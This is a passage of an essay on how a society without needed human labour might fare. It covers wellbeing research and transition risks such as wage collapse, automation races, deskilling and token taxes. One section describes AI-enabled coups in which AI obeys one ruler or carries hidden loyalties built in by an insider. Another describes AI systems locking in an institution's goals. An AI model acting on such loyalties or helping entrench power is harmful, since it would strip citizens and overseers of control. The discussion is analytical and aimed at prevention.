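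Selection probably explains part of the difference between 0.54 and 0.19, since people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs. *A meta-analysis of unemployment risk factors for middle-aged workers* (Shiri, Poutanen and colleagues, 2025) found that workers aged 40 to 64 with mental health conditions had a 48% higher risk of later unemployment. The analysis by Gedikli and colleagues suggests that unemployment and poor mental health each make the other more likely, so people can get trapped in both.

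When a business closes, healthy and unhealthy employees lose their jobs together, so poor health is less likely to explain who becomes unemployed. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a 2025 review, includes a study of 6,867 older Americans that found no link between job loss from closures and depressive symptoms. A smaller American study in the review did link involuntary job loss to more symptoms. In a Belgian panel of 11,909 adults, depression rose with financial strain but not with unemployment itself, which suggests that much of the harm comes from lost income.

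Stigma also matters. Gedikli and colleagues found that unemployment harms men more than women and that the harm depends on how strongly a society expects people to work. An earlier analysis they cite found more distress among unemployed people who were more committed to work. But losing a job can be distressing even when few people would blame the worker. *Job Loss Due to COVID-19* cites Australian data in which people who lost work because of the pandemic had up to 8.4 times the odds of high distress. They had also lost income and were living through lockdowns, so we can't tell from these figures how much of their distress came from no longer being needed.

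### One day a week

In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined how much work people need for a job to protect their mental health. They used British survey data on nearly 85,000 people from 2009 to 2018. They compared each person with themselves in other years, so lasting differences in character or upbringing could not explain the results, and controlled for household income and health.

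Unemployed men who began working one to eight hours a week gained 1.11 points on a 36-point mental health scale, and women gained 0.93. Among those who began working 36 to 40 hours, men gained 1.78 points and women gained 1.16. The shortest jobs gave men about 62% of the full-time benefit and women about 80%, though the estimate for men is imprecise. Among people who already had jobs, no number of hours was clearly best.

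There were exceptions. Men who had been outside the labour market, for example because of long-term illness, showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours a week. Unemployed women's life satisfaction did not clearly rise until they worked 20 to 24 hours. Kamerāde and colleagues suspect that British benefit rules, which change at 16 hours, partly explain these differences. The study measured only short-term effects.

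The study held household income constant, and eight hours of work can't structure a whole week, so neither pay nor structure seems likely to explain most of the gain. The remaining explanations are that even a Saturday job in a bakery lets a woman stop calling herself unemployed, and that other people rely on her to turn up. The survey can't separate these because every job in it brought both.

Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that societies short of work should share it out by reducing everyone's hours. Their result suggests that the economy's need for human labour could fall a long way before people lost the psychological benefits of employment. It doesn't show what would happen if no one had any paid work.

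### Retirement

Retired people show that people can stop doing needed work without being miserable. In the analysis by Paul and colleagues, retired people felt less useful than employed people, but they had nearly as much status and no clear shortage of money. In the studies that compared them directly with unemployed people, they felt somewhat more useful.

People in poor health tend to retire early, so comparing retirees with workers can make retirement seem to cause illnesses that came before it. Economists avoid this problem by comparing people who have just reached pension age with people a few months younger, who are otherwise similar but much less likely to have stopped work. Peter Eibich used this method with German data in 2015 and found that retirement improved people's mental health and how healthy they felt, partly because they slept more, exercised more and no longer had stress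 from work.

Stopping work may, however, harm some groups even when it is voluntary and they still have an income. Andreas Kuhn and colleagues studied an Austrian rule that let older workers in some regions stop work earlier than similar workers elsewhere. Men in manual jobs who stopped earlier were more likely to die before 73, but women who stopped earlier were not.

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German data to follow people who were already unemployed when they reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, and nobody needed their work any more than before, but their life satisfaction rose substantially. The natural explanation is that society expects unemployed people to be working but doesn't expect this of pensioners. The study comes close to isolating the effect of stigma, and suggests that stigma causes much of the misery of unemployment.

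Being needed may still be important. Many pensioners look after grandchildren or a sick partner, so they still labour in the wide sense. They can also feel that they have done their share, which someone who had never worked could not.

### Money without job loss

Cash trials and lotteries, by contrast, have the advantage of giving people money without taking away their jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest recent American trial, which randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Texas and Illinois. The larger payment raised recipients' household income by about 40%. At least 96% of participants answered the main follow-up surveys.

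According to the 2026 revision of the paper, recipients' yearly income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 relative to the comparison group. The share of recipients in work fell by 4.1 percentage points, and recipients worked between one and two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much.

Participants recorded whole days in a phone app, in 15-minute intervals. Recipients gained only about 12 minutes a day and spent most of it on leisure, travel other than commuting, and various other activities. The results ruled out even small increases in childcare, exercise and self-improvement. Time with friends, with children or alone barely changed. This may disappoint anyone who hopes that free time will go to study and care, but 12 minutes a day is too little to take up a demanding new activity.

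Recipients' wellbeing improved in the first year of the trial, but the gain was no longer statistically significant by the second year and had disappeared by the end. This is evidence that people get used to extra money. It is weak evidence about whether people keep a sense of purpose when their work is not needed, because most recipients who had jobs kept them, so their employers still needed them, and everyone knew that the payments would stop.

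Smaller trials of guaranteed income have the same limitation, because the payments led hardly anyone to stop working. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

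Lottery prizes can be much larger, and winners keep them. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. But it was small, at roughly 0.04 standard deviations for each $100,000, and the effect on mental health was even smaller. Related research on Swedish winners found that their yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize. Most evidently kept working, whether because they liked it, because others expected it or because the prize was too small to live on. A windfall therefore needn't spoil people's lives, but most of these winners were still doing work that somebody needed.

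### Why no study observes a post-labour society

Everyone in these studies lived among people whose work was needed. Even in Marienthal, the shopkeepers, the doctor and the farmers who supplied the food were still working. Researchers can take away one person's job, or look for a place where many jobs have disappeared, but they can't make a whole society's labour unnecessary.

This is more than a problem of scale. Let W(own, others) be a person's wellbeing, which depends on whether others need her work and on whether anyone needs theirs. An ideal study of unemployment would measure

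W(needed, needed) − W(not needed, needed)

but the claim about a post-labour economy concerns

W(needed, needed) − W(not needed, not needed).

Suppose an employed woman rates her life at 7 out of 10, and would rate it at 6 if she lost her job while her friends kept theirs. If she and her friends all became redundant together, her rating could be 7.5 or 4, and no existing study measures it.

Changing norms could raise that number. People would not be ashamed of lacking a job if nobody had one, and the German results on retirement suggest that this alone would remove much of the harm. Free time might also be worth more. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found that unemployed Americans feel better at weekends, by about as much as workers do, largely because their friends and families are free. In a post-labour society, people would be free to see each other every day. Some people already justify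 working less on grounds other than need. *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-being and Mental Health* reports that people often explained their short hours by a wish for more freedom and autonomy.

But norms could also make things worse. Pensioners may enjoy their rest partly because others think they have earned it, and that reason would disappear if nobody had ever worked. An unemployed person today can still hope that someone will need her again. The belief that work matters may also persist. A study of the large American trial, summarised on the economist Sarah Miller's *New Research* page, found some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important. If people kept judging one another by a standard that nobody could meet, the shame of unemployment might spread to everyone.

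### The first generation and the later ones

The evidence of harm is much stronger for the people who would lose their jobs than for their descendants. An average rise in distress of 0.19 standard deviations is modest, but some people could still suffer severely, and the harm could be far greater in a sudden transition without secure incomes. Preventing this harm would be worthwhile even if it lasted only one generation.

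The loss would be permanent only if it also affected people who had never expected to work. Jahoda's account gives reasons both to expect this and to doubt it. As Paul and colleagues explain, she thought people struggle without a timetable because schools and employers have accustomed them to one since early childhood, so children raised differently might never have this difficulty. But she also thought the five needs were deep-seated and older than modern employment. If the need to feel useful is part of human nature, later generations would feel it too, though they might meet it through friendship, family or public life.

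There is very little direct evidence on how children fare when work is not needed. The children of Marienthal asked for less at Christmas, but they were poor and surrounded by discouraged adults. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared its casino profits among its members since 1996. Randall Akee and colleagues found that children from poor families that received the money stayed in school longer and committed fewer minor crimes. This suggests that growing up with an unearned income needn't harm children, but their parents mostly kept working, as did nearly everyone around them.

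The Swedish survey covered people up to 22 years after the draws, and the American trial paid people for three years. Neither study followed children who grew up expecting that their work would never be needed, or their grandchildren. The studies therefore give good reason to worry about the transition, but almost no basis for confident predictions, good or bad, about how people would live a century later.

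### A study that would tell more

A better study would keep people's income, schedule, social contact and status the same and change only whether anyone needed their work. Researchers could guarantee residents of several dozen small towns a comfortable income for life and invite them to spend two mornings a week testing the local water. In half of the towns, the waterworks would rely on their results. In the other half, residents would know that a machine had already tested the same water and that the waterworks would use its results instead. Both groups would have the same training, colleagues and public thanks. A lasting difference in wellbeing between the groups would be evidence of how being needed affects people, provided the thanks meant as much to both.

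A simple trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. A trial that gave income to whole towns would need more, because people in the same town influence one another. If 2% of the variation in wellbeing lay between towns and each town supplied 100 participants, each group would need roughly three times as many people, or about 13 towns. Researchers could also give the same income to individuals elsewhere whose neighbours still worked. If those individuals fared worse than residents of towns where everyone received it, that would suggest that norms matter.

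The Baltimore Experience Corps trial randomly assigned 702 older people to help in primary schools or to join a comparison group. The volunteers felt more strongly than the comparison group that they were contributing to others. But volunteering also gave them a timetable and company, and no group did similar work that nobody needed, so the trial can't isolate the effect of being needed.

Even the better study would take place in a world that still needed surgeons and electricians, and residents could move away to do such work. Researchers would learn the most about later generations if they also followed the children born in these towns, but they couldn't say whether those children missed being needed until the children had grown up.

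## Whether the transition must be catastrophic or irreversible

A good labour-free society could be possible, but people might fail to reach it. The islanders who own their machines in equal shares live well, but a town whose workers earn $30,000 each and own no compute would first have to change to that arrangement. During the transition, its people could run out of money, lose their say in government or forget how to run the waterworks. If any of these losses became permanent, they would never reach the good society they could have had.

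The transition could fail in at least four ways. Wages could collapse before people have another income. A small group could take power once it needed few helpers. Competition could push firms and states to replace people even if nobody wanted that. People could also lose the skills they would need to take over the work again. For each failure, it matters whether it is inevitable, likely if nobody acts, or avoidable, and what avoiding it would require.

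### Wages may fall before other income arrives

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a collection of small tasks that differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do more of the tasks. This automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, but it also pushes them down by crowding workers into the tasks that remain. Investment in new machines pushes wages back up because it makes the remaining human work more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

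With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output while labour is scarce is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Once Φ exceeds K/(K + L), there are too few machines to do everything that machines can do, so some people work alongside them on the same tasks. A worker then adds only as much as one more unit of capital would, and output is simply A × (K + L).

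The table applies these formulas to Korinek and Suh's starting point, with capital, output and wages all set to 100 at the outset.

| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 80% | 100 | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 80% | 500 | 345 | 310 | 59% |
| 100% | 500 | 562 | 36 | 4% |

If automation jumps to 80% of tasks before capital grows, wages fall by more than half, even though the remaining fifth still needs people. If capital has grown fivefold by then, wages triple. At full automation, wages drop to 36, and more capital no longer raises them.

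Average wages don't fall in Restrepo's model, where compute and skill are the only scarce inputs. In the present model, workers also need ordinary capital. Full automation roughly triples what a unit of capital can earn, so workers can no longer afford the equipment that made them productive.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If automation continues at its traditional pace, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. In the last scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start growing again around year nine, once investment has caught up.

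These are illustrations, and different assumptions give very different results. If a fixed resource such as minerals earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even at the traditional pace of automation. If machines also speed up research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages after all.

The households in the model own all the capital, so they get richer while their wages fall. Most real families own too little capital to make up for lost wages and would need help from somewhere else. By the table's figures, restoring total wages to their old level would take about 28% of output if automation reached 80% with no extra capital, but about 8% after full automation with five times the capital. The money would be hardest to find in the middle of the transition, before the economy had become very rich.

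A temporary fall in wages can have lasting effects. A family that sold its shares in year four to pay the rent would not get them back when wages recovered in year nine, and would have sold them just before they became most valuable.

In this model, wages inevitably fall if machines can do every task and society lets them, but transfers or slower automation can prevent destitution. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that limits automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government doesn't need to intervene until year 14. Its limits reduce output only slightly at first, but the loss eventually approaches everything the economy could have produced. Slowing automation for a decade while people acquire other income would therefore sacrifice far less output than holding it back for ever.

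### Taking power with few collaborators

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. People who attempt coups have always needed others to carry weapons, run communications and keep offices open. Some coups have failed because soldiers refused to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

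Suppose each person who joins a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, and one that needs five has a 77% chance. Machines that did the work of the other 95 people would remove most of the risk of exposure.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that governments later buy. Or a few people could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

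Machines could make a coup possible before they made human labour economically unnecessary, because they would have to replace only the people whose cooperation the coup requires. Almost everyone else could still have a job, so high employment would be poor evidence of safety.

Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, so the argument that one could happen rests on the history of ordinary coups and on forecasts about AI. Such a coup is not inevitable. Governments could require military AI to obey the law rather than a particular person, let independent inspectors look for hidden loyalties, and give courts, legislatures and rival parties access to systems as capable as the executive's. The direct drawbacks are inspections, slower purchases and some loss of secrecy, which are small compared with the potential harm. But these rules need to be in place before the military systems are deployed,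 because someone who already commands a loyal machine army has little reason to accept an inspection.

### Competition that leaves everyone worse off

Firms might automate too much even if they all foresaw that it would hurt them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a market in which each firm's workers are also the other firms' customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages, but all the firms share the loss of that worker's spending.

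Their illustrative values can be converted to dollars for a worker who earns $50,000. AI can do her job for $15,000, so replacing her saves her employer $35,000. She recovers 30% of her lost pay from a new job or benefits. She spent half her income in this market, so the market loses $17,500 in sales. With ten equal firms, the firm that replaced her loses only $1,750 of those sales.

Automation also costs more with each further task, because the remaining tasks are harder to hand over. Suppose this cost rises steadily from nothing for a firm's first job to $50,000 for its last. Acting alone, each firm would automate 66.5% of its jobs. With a binding agreement to maximise their joint profits, firms would automate 35%. Automation would raise profit by about $3,060 per original job with the agreement, but by only about $580 without it. Without the agreement, therefore, owners would lose most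 of their potential gain and more workers would lose their jobs.

Firms that see the problem will still automate, because each does better by automating regardless of what its rivals do. Every firm in a voluntary agreement to limit automation would therefore be tempted to cheat. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income supports people but leaves this incentive unchanged, and that giving workers shares in their firms reduces excess automation without ending it. A tax on each automated job ends the excess if it equals the loss that the firm imposes on others, which is $15,750 in the example.

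The basic version of the model is deliberately simple, with firms choosing once, owners spending nothing in the market, and AI lowering costs without raising output. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the result survives when they relax the last two assumptions. A more serious limit is that firms lose from layoffs only while workers are important customers. If most sales went to other automated companies, as Drago and Laine fear, layoffs would hardly reduce any firm's revenue. Firms would then have no shared interest in restraint, and even a perfect agreement between them would not protect workers.

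States face a similar problem, but there is no government above them to levy the tax. Suppose one country keeps people in essential work and grows by 2% a year, while a rival of equal size automates fully and grows by 18%, the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations. After 20 years the rival's economy is about 18 times as large. The first country might have preferred that neither automate fully, but it could not safely hold back alone.

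Excessive automation is therefore likely by default, but a government can correct it among firms in its own market. Restraint between countries is harder, though not hopeless. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, competing countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly because the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. However, substitutes for those chemicals were fairly cheap, whereas a country that gave up full automation could forgo most of its potential income. Countries would give up much less under an agreement to keep human soldiers in command, or to give every citizen a share in the machines, than under an agreement to stop automating.

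### Losing the skills to take tasks back

People who rely on machines may get worse at working without them. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal and found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. The Polish researchers did not assign colonoscopies at random, so a change in patients or season could explain some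 of the fall.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The rate changed little for the six experienced doctors, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

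Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it. Relying on AI may weaken doctors' attention only until the AI is removed. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting decline. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

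All these doctors had learned to work without AI before they used it, but later generations might not. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later examinations, but they studied only six people. Doctors using a system that marks polyps also still have to steer the camera and decide what to remove. No study has followed a profession that stopped training people altogether.

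If careers last 40 years and a profession's members are evenly spread across career stages, a quarter will still be working 30 years after training stops, and none will be after 40. Skills are therefore likely to be lost wherever machines take over completely, but a society can preserve those it considers vital. Carpenters rebuild Japan's Ise shrine every 20 years, which gives each generation a chance to learn from the one before. A country could likewise pay a few thousand people to keep practising surgery, farming and the operation of power stations by hand.

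Even if people kept all their skills, taking the tasks back would greatly reduce output. In the last row of the table of wages, machines can do everything and output is 562. If people took back the 39% of tasks that only they could do at the start, output would fall by three-quarters, to about 138. People would be much more likely to accept that loss in an emergency than as a permanent policy. The most useful skills to preserve are therefore those needed to check the machines, shut them down safely and keep everyone alive while somebody repairs them.

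### Why protections may have to come first

Human labour is still widely needed in late 2026. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers, though, as its title indicates, it reports no general loss of work. AI companies report faster change in their own research. Anthropic said in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That figure is self-reported and based on ratings produced by Anthropic's own models.

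Most workers can therefore still bargain for shares, taxes on machines and legal protections, because a strike would hurt. But like the town's workers when their wages were secure, they may see little reason to start. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so a politician who proposed a new tax in the early years would be addressing a problem voters had not yet felt.

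Public finances give another reason to act early. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing labour:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from about 40% when labour earns 66% of income to about 4% when labour earns 4%. Governments would lose their main source of revenue just as more people needed support.

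Irwin and colleagues propose research into a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and produce. AI companies already charge by the token, so the tax would be a percentage added to the bill. The government of the country where the customer lives would collect it, so countries without AI companies would benefit too, and a company could not avoid the tax by moving its computers abroad.

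Companies might under-report their tokens, so the firms that rent out computing power would check the numbers against their own records. If that failed, the tax authority could charge a standard rate for the type of model. As a last resort, inspectors would get access to the model. Irwin and colleagues accept that reliable methods for the first two steps don't exist yet. They also suggest an international register of advanced chips, because a company that runs a free model on its own computers would avoid the checks.

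They want governments to pass such a tax early, because a state that lives on revenue from AI may stop caring what its citizens want. They also answer several objections:

- *The tax would discourage innovation and slow the spread of cheap AI.* They would exempt small companies and start charging only once AI was transforming the economy.
- *The United States or China could block it.* American threats of tariffs over European taxes on digital services show that this is a real danger. Their answer is for a group of countries, such as the European Union, to act together.
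- *A tax on computation would be easier to audit.* They reply that if a more efficient model needed half as much computation to do the same work, revenue from that tax would halve.
- *It would be a bureaucratic nightmare.* They expect the cost to be small beside the revenue that governments would otherwise lose.

The reply about efficiency works only for a fixed charge per token. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the price, so if the more efficient model also became half as expensive, revenue from their tax would halve. They would also exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI might then pay nothing. The token tax could raise money, but it would not make firms take into account the harm they do to one another, which is the purpose of the automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend.

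A parliament could pass the tax now at a rate of zero and have the rate rise automatically as labour's share of income falls. Companies would have little reason to fight a tax they might never pay, and workers would not have to campaign for it after losing their leverage. A later parliament could still repeal it, just as Alaska's politicians cut the oil dividend.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's essay on the same four scenarios, concludes that policy must be adaptive because the scenarios differ so much. That is good advice for tax rates, which a government can adjust as it learns how fast wages are changing. It applies less well to votes, courts and ownership, because people need these to make a government adapt.

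### How a loss could become permanent

Even a terrible transition would not destroy humanity's long-term potential if people could later recover. Tyrannies have always ended, because rulers died, their successors had other ideas, subjects rebelled or rivals invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove each of these causes.

An AI system doesn't age, and its operators can store exact copies of it. If they keep three copies of each piece of information and restore any copy that differs from the other two, errors become rare. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error between checks, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%, and more copies would make it smaller. An institution could use the same method to compare its working AI systems with stored originals and replace any whose goals had drifted. These systems could also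 police the population without tiring or changing sides.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if people knew how to give AI systems lasting goals, an institution powerful enough to have no dangerous rivals could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely.

Lock-in would make some failures of the transition much worse than others. Poverty could be reversed if a later government taxed the machines and paid everyone. But a group that seized power could use lock-in to prevent any later government from replacing it. As long as rival states remain, none of them can lock in an outcome for the whole world, but each may be unable to stop the race, and the eventual winner might face no opposition.

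The same methods could protect good institutions. AI systems could guard elections and refuse to help anyone who tried to cancel them. But a society that made all its rules permanent would also make its mistakes permanent. If the United States had been able to do this in 1800, slavery would still be legal there. It would be safer to entrench a few protections that let people change everything else, such as regular elections, free speech and the power to replace the AI systems that enforce the law.

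### Small risks over a long time

Surviving the first years of a labour-free economy would not secure humanity's long-term prospects if some danger of permanent loss remained. If the chance of such a loss is 5% in every decade, the chance of avoiding it for 50 decades is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves each decade, the chance of avoiding it over the same period is about 90%. The table also includes a case in which the risk falls more slowly. In that case, the risk is 5% divided by the number of the decade, which gives 2.5% in the second decade and 0.5% in the tenth.

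| Risk of permanent loss | Chance of avoiding it for 10 decades | For 50 decades | For 100 decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every decade | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 5% divided by the number of the decade | 86% | 80% | 77% |
| 5%, halving every decade | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the slowly falling case, the chance shrinks towards zero over an extremely long time. When the risk keeps halving, the chance never drops below about 90%, because the later risks add up to no more than the first. A society therefore has to keep reducing the danger quickly, but it doesn't have to eliminate it at once.

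These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The risk could plausibly stay constant if people still depended on their rulers' goodwill, since each new government could abandon them. It could plausibly fall if, with each decade, more people held secure shares, methods for inspecting AI improved, and governments had a longer record of giving up power after losing elections. In the halving case, about half of the total risk falls in the first decade, when the protections would be newest and people would have had the least practice using them.
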